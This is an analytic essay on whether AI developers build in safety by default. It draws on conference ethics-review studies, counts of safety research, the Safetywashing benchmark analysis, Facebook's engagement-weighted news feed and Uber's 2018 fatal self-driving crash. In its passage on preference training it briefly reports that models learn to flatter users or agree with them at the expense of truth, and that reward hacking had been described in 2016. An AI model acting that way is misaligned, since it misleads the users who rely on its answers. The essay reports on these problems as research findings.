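NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its handbook that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should generally reward authors for being open about possible harm. This is sensible, because punishing authors for such openness would discourage it. It also means that an author loses little by answering "no". The conference's code of ethics is firmer on a few points. It bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and tells authors to consider foreseeable ways their technology could injure or kill people.

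ICML still requires every paper to have an impact statement, but it provides a standard one that authors may copy if their work has the familiar consequences of machine learning. The standard statement says that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether they have more to say, because ethics reviewers will see the statement if someone flags the paper later.

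ICLR requires authors to state how they used AI in their work. It recommends, but does not require, that authors who see ethical problems in their work write a statement about them. ICLR says its code of ethics is a set of guiding principles and "should not be seen as prescriptive".

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examines two music research conferences, one where ethics statements were optional and one where they were compulsory. The first, held in 2024, gave authors an optional extra page for ethics. Only 37 of its 133 papers used the page, and eight of those did not discuss the ethical effects of the work. At the second, 49 of the 50 papers on AI included the compulsory statement, but most statements were a paragraph that followed the wording of the instructions, covering matters such as funding and consent, and went little further. The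 conferences attract different kinds of work, which limits the comparison, but the results suggest that requiring a statement affects how many authors write one more than how much thought they give to ethics.

Barnett and colleagues want NeurIPS to reconsider its checklist. They call it long and tedious and say it does not reach readers. NeurIPS does publish the checklist with each accepted paper, but after the references and appendices.

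At both NeurIPS and ICML, reviewers can flag a paper for ethics reviewers, who then comment on it. Only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases.

### What happens after a flag

A rejected paper usually goes to another conference, where the authors can either address an ethical concern or hope that nobody raises it again. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) investigated which of the two happens. They used ICLR because it is the only one of the three conferences that publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

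They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, together with 185,194 reviews, and searched the reviews for a ticked ethics-review box. They found 2,498 flagged papers, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. Flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

Finding the later versions was difficult, since authors often change a paper's title, its summary or even the list of authors. The team searched a public index of research papers for possible matches, ranked them by similarity and kept the 601 best. They then read each pair of papers and concluded that 446 were the same project. For each one they located the original concern, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and assigned the case to one of five groups:

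| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly a change of wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

"Procedures" here covers matters such as consent, oversight and access to data, and "methods" covers the data, models, tests and experimental design. Adding a paragraph about the danger of misuse counts only as a change of wording. In 76 cases, or 17%, the authors changed the research itself by adding safety tests, obtaining approval from a review board, removing identifying details or restricting access to data. In the other 370 cases, they left the flagged part of the research as it was.

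Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and offered concessions that were missing from the later version. They had little reason to keep these promises, because in most of the 25 cases only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and a new panel might well overlook it. NeurIPS also tells its reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, because doing so could reveal who wrote the paper.

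The team invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three agreed. The first said that reviews serve "mostly to filter out papers" and that the revisions were largely another table and more metrics. The second accepted several criticisms as fair but saw review as an "editorial process". The second researcher's group cut the disputed material, rewrote the introduction and recruited 5,000 people for another round of labelling. The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods essentially unchanged and compared review to a coin flip. Three volunteers are too few to represent the field, but their accounts fit the pattern in the larger sample.

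The headline figure of 83% may not apply to all flagged papers, because the study covers only those that ICLR rejected or that their authors withdrew. The other 641 were presumably accepted, and a conference has the most power over a paper it is about to accept. NeurIPS used that power in seven of its 13 cases in 2020. The study also misses authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. The team could trace only 446 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers, about 24%. Nobody knows how many of the untraced projects were dropped for ethical reasons, but if 100 were, adding them to the 76 cases of real change would raise the share from 17% to 32%.

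Other weaknesses could push the figure the opposite way. An author may have added a safety test for reasons unrelated to the flag, and we can't tell the motive by comparing two versions. The study also has no comparison group. If authors ignored technical criticism just as often after a rejection, the result would be about peer review in general and not about ethics. Some flags were probably mistaken too, and leaving the research unchanged was the right response to those.

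The study's main limitation as evidence about safety by default is that "ethics" covers a wide range of concerns. Of the 25 cases that the team read in full, nine concerned fairness and discrimination, six concerned responsible research practice, and six fell into a combined category of privacy, security and safety. Many of these disputes have little to do with whether a product will hurt someone. The study does show that a conference's objection seldom changes a project once the work is done and the paper has been rejected.

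Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose earlier flags and say what they did about them. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the concern without revealing the old reviews or scores to the paper's new reviewers. They also want an ethics check before the main experiments, which would address the timing objection Prunkl and colleagues raised five years earlier.

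### How much research is about safety

Researchers' interest in safety can also be measured by counting the papers about it. A 2026 count used a language model to classify, from titles and abstracts, all 55,794 papers that the three conferences had accepted since 2019. The model put 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, under AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS because the meeting opens on 6 December, according to its *2026 Conference* page.

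The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research worldwide, arrived at a lower figure. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at about 2% of all AI research, or some 45,000 articles, between 2018 and 2023. The number of safety articles grew by 312% over that time, but the rest of the field grew too.

ETO's lower share is surprising at first, because its much wider definition of safety should produce a larger share, all else being equal. ETO tried to count everything "in the ballpark", including security. The conference count used a narrow definition, centred on the most advanced models and on systems that pursue the wrong goals, and put fairness, truthfulness and reliability into separate classes.

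The percentages differ mostly because their denominators differ. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, the total is about 2.25 million, roughly 40 times as many papers as the conference count examined. Most of those articles apply AI to other subjects or appear in less selective places, and safety research may well be concentrated at the leading conferences. ETO's figure also stops at 2023, and safety's share of conference papers rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024. Both projects used software to classify papers and treat the category boundaries as fuzzy, so neither percentage is exact.

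| | Conference count | ETO |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2019 to 2026 | 2018 to 2023 |
| Meaning of "safety" | Narrow | Very broad |
| Safety papers | 2,328 | About 45,000 |
| Share of all papers counted | 4.2% | About 2% |

Engineers may build in safety by default even if only a small share of papers are about it. If safety is an ordinary part of engineering, as it is for bridges, engineers will deal with it in papers about other things, and few papers will be about safety itself. Counting safety papers misses that work, so finding it requires reading ordinary papers to see what their authors care about.

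### What ordinary papers value

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, for the reasons the authors gave for their work. For example, they counted a claim that a method beats earlier ones towards performance, and a claim that it needs less computing power towards efficiency.

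Performance was the most common value. Generalisation (working on new data), efficiency and building on past work were also near the top. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed any potential for harm.

This is stronger evidence against safety by default than the small number of safety papers, because it concerns mainstream research, where built-in safety ought to appear. However, all 100 papers predate the 2020 rule, and highly cited papers are not typical. An author may also have thought about harm but left it out of a short technical paper. An engineer's article on a new steel for bridges can leave out the danger of collapse because building codes deal with it, but machine learning had nothing comparable in those years.

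Still, hardly any of these authors discussed harm on their own initiative, whereas 90% of NeurIPS authors wrote a statement when the conference asked directly in 2020, a year after the last of these papers appeared. Most researchers could evidently say something about the effects of their work, but did not normally do so.

### When a safety score measures something else

More papers on safety will help only if they measure it properly. Researchers usually measure safety with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether benchmarks labeled as safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability.

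The researchers first gave each of a large group of language models a single capability score, a weighted average of its results on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They chose the weights using principal component analysis, a standard technique, so that the score would best capture the differences between the models. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on each safety benchmark.

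The measure they used was a rank correlation. It is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. If there is no relation it is close to 0. Where there are no ties, the formula is:

1 − 6 × (d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and each d is the difference between a model's positions on the two tests. The following figures are invented:

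| Model | Capability | Truthfulness test | Manipulation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 62 |
| B | 50 | 48 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 58 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 66 | 60 |

The order on the truthfulness test is the same as for capability, except that B and C have swapped places. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the manipulation test, which measures how well a model resists being talked into breaking its rules, the squared differences add up to 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. A company that releases model E can announce a record truthfulness score without having worked on truthfulness, because building a more capable model was enough to raise the score.

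Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing to present progress in capability as progress in safety. Many of the benchmarks they examined could be used this way. Scores on a widely used test of truthfulness and on a test of moral knowledge rose closely with capability, though scores on tests of social bias generally did not. More capable models scored as less safe on a test of dangerous knowledge about weapons, because they knew more.

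These results support both sides of the argument. Pinker claimed that interpreting people's intentions and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, and for some properties he seems to have been roughly right. A model that knows more gives fewer false answers, without any separate safety effort by its makers. Other properties don't improve, or get worse, unless developers deliberately work on them. A defender of safety by default would therefore have to show that companies do this work even when it doesn't raise the scores that sell models.

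Companies with more capable models may also spend more on safety training, and a correlation cannot separate the two effects. A benchmark that closely tracks capability may also measure something that matters to users. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to report the correlation with capability for any new safety benchmark, and to focus safety research on problems that greater capability will not solve. Neither of the two counts of safety papers is based on this distinction, so both may include work that mainly makes models more capable.

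### From conference papers to products

One objection to all this evidence is that it concerns conference papers rather than the products companies build. An academic who spends only an hour on an impact statement may have no influence on any deployed system, and a careful product team may never write a paper.

Many of the people who write conference papers work at companies. In Ashurst and colleagues' data, 122 of the NeurIPS 2020 papers came entirely from industry and another 613 had authors from both industry and universities, together making up 39% of the total. Google had authors on 13% of papers, more than any university. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of highly cited papers with a company author had more than doubled in a decade, from 24% to 55%. Companies also take part in safety research. In the 2026 conference count, Google DeepMind had authors on 107 safety papers,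 OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. In ETO's broader figures for 2019 to 2024, Microsoft has 326 safety articles, Amazon 194 and Meta 124.

Barnett and colleagues examined 25 prominent papers on AI music, 20 of which had at least one industry author. Thirteen included an ethics statement, and only two discussed the risk that a model might infringe copyright. At the music conference with the optional page, 13 of the 29 substantive statements raised that risk. Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies may be wary of admitting the problem, although they did not ask the authors.

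Research ideas also reach products, sometimes quickly. The transformer did, and so has some safety research. Paul Christiano and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind presented *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* at NeurIPS in 2017. People watched pairs of short clips of a machine's behaviour and chose the better one, and a second model learned from their choices to produce a reward signal. After about 900 choices, a simulated robot could do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, presented the results at NeurIPS in 2022 and used much the same approach to train ChatGPT.

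Training models on human preferences is probably the best example in favour of safety by default. Researchers who were worried about badly specified objectives developed the method, and a company adopted it because it made a better product. The design also has a flaw, because the model learns to produce what raters like, and raters can be wrong or easily pleased. Well before 2025, researchers had measured the resulting sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth. A widely read paper had described reward hacking in 2016. Employees of AI companies wrote much of that research.

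## Facebook's news feed and the search for a better objective

Facebook's News Feed is the stream of posts people see when they open the site. In 2019, when outsiders knew little about how Facebook ranked posts, LeCun and Russell each used the feed as evidence against the other's position. Two years later Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave American regulators a large collection of internal documents. Newspapers used such documents to report what the feed rewarded, what staff had found wrong with it and how the company responded.

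### How a feed ranker works

People's friends, groups and favourite pages produce far more posts than anyone could read. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day and that each user reads only a few hundred. A social media company makes its money from advertisements, so it wants people to enjoy the site and stay, but that goal is too vague to determine which post to show next. Companies therefore use engagement as a proxy objective, meaning the recordable actions users take on a post, such as clicking, liking, commenting and sharing.

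A ranker first drops illegal posts and selects a set of candidates. Models trained on past behaviour then estimate how likely this particular user is to take each possible action on each candidate. The ranker multiplies every probability by a number of points and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is the probability of one action, such as a comment, and each w is the number of points that action earns. The highest-scoring post goes to the top. The models learn the probabilities from data, but staff choose the points, so the feed can go wrong even when every prediction is accurate. Facebook's version is more elaborate. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that its predictions could draw on more than 10,000 signals and that some factors counted against a post.

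### From clicks to "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook has changed its objective several times. LeCun wrote in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that it had stopped maximising clicks "several years ago" and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion in about 2017. Both measures were flawed, because misleading headlines attract clicks and people can spend hours on videos they don't much value.

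In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced a new objective for the news feed. Fortune (2018) quoted him as telling product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and to help people have "more meaningful social interactions", which staff shortened to MSI. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) wrote for the News Feed team that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to interact with and rank those posts higher. Zuckerberg gave wellbeing as the reason, claiming that research found social media could be good for people when they used it to connect with those they cared about (GBH, 2018). He also warned that people would probably spend less time on Facebook.

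The company had a second, less public motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cites internal memos showing that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. In a training video, an employee said Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then made what seems to have been a sincere commercial case for safety by default: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

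Under the new points system, a like earned one point. A reshare without added text or an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" earned five, and a significant comment or a message earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

### A holiday photo and a quarrel

Suppose the ranker is choosing between two posts for one user. The first is a friend's holiday photo. In the second, another friend attacks the council's plan to close a road to cars, and neighbours are arguing in the comments. The example uses invented probabilities and Facebook's point values. It leaves out the multipliers because both posts come from friends.

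| Action | Points | Chance for the photo | Chance for the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 3% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 6% |
| Comment | 30 | 1% | 4% |
| **Score** | | **0.70** | **1.53** |

The user is almost seven times as likely to like the photo as the quarrel, but the quarrel scores more than twice as high and goes to the top of the feed. Comments account for 1.20 of the quarrel's 1.53 points, and the formula treats friendly and insulting comments the same.

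The emoji had the same problem. Zuckerberg once told users they could click the angry face to show that they disliked something, but each click counted as five likes and made Facebook show similar posts more often. People who wanted attention also learned to exploit the formula. Merrill and Oremus report that until 2020 a comment containing only a full stop counted as 15 likes, and that people often used such comments to push posts up the feed.

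### What Facebook's own researchers found

Early on, a Facebook employee asked in a message whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would produce "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", and a colleague replied that it was possible (Nieman Lab, 2021).

In August 2018, seven months after the announcement, Facebook tested the new ranking. Time spent on the site had gone down, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The fall in comments had slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. People also found posts from close friends and family more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. The change had worked by the company's main measures, but many of the users data scientists surveyed that summer thought their feeds had got worse.

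People outside Facebook raised the same problem. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best on its platform. One BuzzFeed post about the faults of white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while its posts about animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had a grievance, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of that year, but Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously and raised it in a memo.

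In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what political parties in Europe had told them about the new ranking. One party in Poland estimated that it had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and blaming Facebook was convenient for them. Still, they describe the ranking changing what people chose to write, an effect that no test of a single user's feed would detect.

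Horwitz and Seetharaman's *Facebook Knows It Encourages Division. Top Executives Nixed Solutions* quotes a slide that staff presented to senior executives in 2018: "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news.

Reason (2021) objected that press coverage of the angry face had overlooked the "love" reaction, which carried the same weight. People used "love" about 25 times as often, clicking it 11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million for the angry face. The objection is fair for the feed as a whole, and it suggests that headlines about five points for anger exaggerated the emoji's effect. It does not rebut the finding about which posts attracted angry reactions. Comments, at 30 points, probably did more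 than any emoji to move arguments up the feed.

### What Facebook changed, and when

| Date | Change or decision |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Facebook makes each emoji reaction worth five likes |
| January 2018 | Zuckerberg announces "meaningful social interactions" |
| 2018 | Facebook cuts reactions to four likes |
| Late 2019 | Facebook drops a plan to give angry reactions less weight worldwide |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook reduces the boost for likely chains of reshares, for civic and health posts only |
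| 2020 | Facebook cuts all reactions to one and a half likes |
| September 2020 | Facebook cuts "angry" to zero and sets "love" and "sad" at two likes |
| August 2021 | Facebook expands tests that give less weight to comments and shares on political posts |

Facebook decided not to act on the 2019 plan, which would have been easy to carry out but required executives to accept that some emotions should count for more than others. Staff disagreed about this. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another noted that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on angry posts. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution", by which they meant treating all emotions alike, had won. Better engineering could not have settled this disagreement, which was about what the feed should be for.

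The other decision was about a boost the ranker gave to posts that it predicted people would share or comment on as the posts passed from person to person. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information slowed the spread of false posts. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. She later told her colleagues how Zuckerberg had answered: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

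Facebook could sometimes reduce harmful content without reducing user activity. After it stopped counting angry reactions when ranking posts, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. The company made the change at least a year after its own researchers began proposing it.

The change also fixed only part of the problem. Suppose the photo's reactions are all "love" and the quarrel's are all "angry". Under the September 2020 weights, with a comment still worth 30 points, the photo scores 0.58 and the quarrel 1.23. The quarrel would still rank higher until Facebook cut the weight of a comment to about eight points.

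### Whether users want what the ranker picks

Internal memos come from staff with their own views, so outside evidence matters. The best outside evidence concerns Twitter, now X, which outsiders could study without the company's help. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranker had chosen for each person, and the team also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order, without being told which was which. They rated each tweet's emotions and politics, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

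The newest tweets were the baseline, which already reflected whom people chose to follow. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet the ranker picked was angrier than about 68% of the baseline tweets.

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with newest |
|---|---|
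| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. A company that judged the ranker by those tests would have kept it, although users said they preferred the simpler feed for political tweets. The same disagreement between behaviour and survey answers had appeared at Facebook in 2018.

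As a remedy, Milli and colleagues also tried reordering each person's tweets by how much the person said they wanted them, which reduced anger and hostility. But most of the reduction came from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. They had only about 20 tweets per person to reorder, so the method might work better on a real feed. Their volunteers were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one platform at one time. It supports what Facebook's researchers found, but it can't show how strong the effect was on Facebook.

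A more recent study suggests why engagement is a poor guide to what people value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation was −0.15 for posts that the ranker moved up. Likes and reposts matched people's values, but replies did so much less, apparently because people often reply to things they object to. X's ranker has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, close to the 30 points Facebook gave a comment. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested their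 explanation by experiment.

### Whether the feed changes political opinions

It is harder to show that an angrier feed divides the public. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 American election that moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less abusive language on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content. After three months, their political attitudes, including their dislike of the other side, had not changed significantly. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* describes two related experiments that also didn't change political attitudes. One reduced posts from like-minded people, and the other reduced reshares.

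These results count against the strongest accusations, but they do not show that the 2018 ranking was harmless. Facebook had already reduced the weight of reactions when the election experiment began. Everyone outside the experiment still had the ordinary feed, so a party in Poland or a publisher in New York had the same reasons as before to write angry posts. Milli and colleagues make this point about the study, and Facebook's researchers had reported such indirect effects in 2019.

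Turning a ranker off may also fail to undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to one of its two feeds for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no such effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after the ranker was off. Neither switch changed how much people disliked the other political side.

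Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did find such a change. They moved hostile political posts up or down within X's ranked feed, a more targeted intervention than replacing the whole ranker. Together, the experiments make it likely that engagement ranking can influence opinions somewhat. The evidence that it makes feeds angrier is much stronger than the evidence that it has made countries more divided.

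### LeCun, Russell and the dates

In 2019 LeCun called the Facebook story "unremarkable". He said the company had noticed bad side effects and corrected them by dropping clicks and time spent as objectives, limiting clickbait and favouring posts from friends. Russell thought the same story proved his own point, because Facebook had dropped those objectives for being wrong, after giving them to a system that was "not super-smart" but was connected to billions of people for hours every day. He added that one had to assume the feed was still pursuing a fixed objective, inside a company built to maximise profit.

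The order of events mostly supports Russell. LeCun offered the move towards posts from friends as a correction, but it was part of the January 2018 change. By the time he wrote, Facebook's staff had recorded users' complaints, the accounts given by the Polish and Spanish parties, and the link between anger and misinformation. LeCun did not run the News Feed and may have known none of this.

LeCun was right that people could change the objective. Facebook changed the weight of reactions three times between 2018 and September 2020, which doesn't fit Russell's picture of a fixed objective. But LeCun had also said that repairs must come whenever bad effects emerged, and they did not. The angry reaction kept extra weight for about three years after an employee first questioned it. Staff noticed the problem quickly, and most of the delay came while executives decided what they were willing to change.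 Zuckerberg's condition that a fix must not materially reduce MSI also made the measure harder to correct, because the company was judging fixes by their effect on the same metric they were meant to correct.

The feed had the kind of safeguard LeCun had in mind. When Facebook's software classified a post as harmful, the ranker could halve its score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and halving that score still left a post at the top of the feed. An employee called it a "scary thought" that these "civic demotions" were not working.

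The original mistake was less obvious at the time than it looks now. Researchers had described reward hacking in 2016, and Nieman Lab mentions a 2017 report that highly partisan publishers were especially good at making readers angry. But Varshney and Alemzadeh, writing about safety in 2016, did not count media recommendation among the usual hazards. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. The 2018 launch is so easier to defend than the refusals of 2019 and 2020, when the company had its own evidence and several proposed fixes.

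### The court cases of 2026

According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), a Los Angeles jury found in March that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a woman, now 20, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict and says it will appeal the New Mexico one. It argues that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

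Neither verdict is about the 2018 ranking. American law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the lawyers in Los Angeles concentrated on design features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos. According to ABC News, the jury determined that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing. That is a conclusion about the company's attitude, and a finding of negligence does not by itself establish what particular executives knew. The memos that reporters obtained are much more specific about the feed's ranking.

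In August Meta settled with 47 states that had accused it of harming children. The Guardian's *Meta settles major US trial over teen social media addiction* (2026) puts the payment at "up to" $17 billion, and PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta also agreed to add stronger protections for children. The settlement ended a federal trial before Zuckerberg's expected testimony, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The states' claims about what the company knew therefore remain allegations.

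The full sum would equal about a fifth of Facebook's 2020 revenue of $86 billion. Costs of that size give a company a commercial reason to make its products safer, but state governments had to go to trial to impose them. Users who disliked the change to their feeds had no comparable way to impose a financial cost on Facebook.

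## Uber's fatal crash in 2018 and Waymo's safety record

Self-driving cars are a good test of whether engineers build in safety when failure is obvious. A crash is sudden, visible and easier to trace to a particular decision than harm from a news feed. Several companies have also used deep learning for the same task with very different results, which allows a comparison. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and its cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers.

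### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry and the street lights were on. A Volvo SUV was approaching at about 44 mph under the control of Uber's experimental driving software, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat. The software located objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

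| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the path |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the path |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
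| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the path |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator takes the wheel |

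The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The sensors worked properly and detected her more than five seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop, but the software mishandled the detection.

### Why the car did not brake

The software predicted where an object would go by assigning it a likely goal based on its type. A bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because Uber's engineers had not included jaywalking in the design. It could still track a person's movement and predict that they would cross there, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

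Each change of label also made the software discard her earlier positions and treat her as a new object. If a person moves from six metres to four metres from the car's lane in two seconds, the two positions are enough to calculate that the person will reach the lane in about four more seconds, but the latest position alone doesn't show that the person is moving. The woman's label changed so often that the software rarely had more than a moment's history of her positions, and it treated unknown objects as stationary.

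When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because the software often detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for each one would have been dangerous. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not warn the operator that the delay had begun. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. If a crash was unavoidable, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

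Uber had also limited how hard the car could brake, to 7 metres per second squared, and how fast the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. The car therefore needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, but it had only 1.2 seconds left. It was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 19.3 metres per second, and police tests found that it could slow by about 9 metres per second squared on that road. Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the car would have stopped in roughly 21 metres if it had braked that hard immediately.

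| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate result |
|---|---|
| The car's full braking, at once | Stops after 21 metres, just short of her |
| Uber's maximum, at once | Hits her at 18 mph |
| Uber's maximum, building up at the permitted pace | Hits her at 35 mph |
| What happened | Hit her at 39 mph |

Brakes take a moment to respond, so even full braking might have ended in a low-speed collision. But removing the one-second delay would have made little difference while the other limits stayed in place.

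In 2019 LeCun asked who would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. Volvo had fitted this model with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's engineers switched it off whenever their own software was driving. They did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the Volvo's brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 slightly different versions of the woman's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track and also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed down considerably. In this situation the standard car was probably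 safer than Uber's modified one.

### What Uber left to the operator

With the automatic brakes off and the software's own braking restricted, the operator was the main protection in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The Board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. (Raji and Dobbe describe the safety culture as the official cause, which goes slightly too far.)

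Psychologists had shown by the early 1990s that people are poor at watching a machine for faults, and that they get worse as the faults become rarer. In September 2017 the Board pointed to the same problem in the Williston crash. That autumn Uber went from two employees in each test car to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, so the company thought one person could supervise the car and record them. The change also let Uber put more cars on the road.

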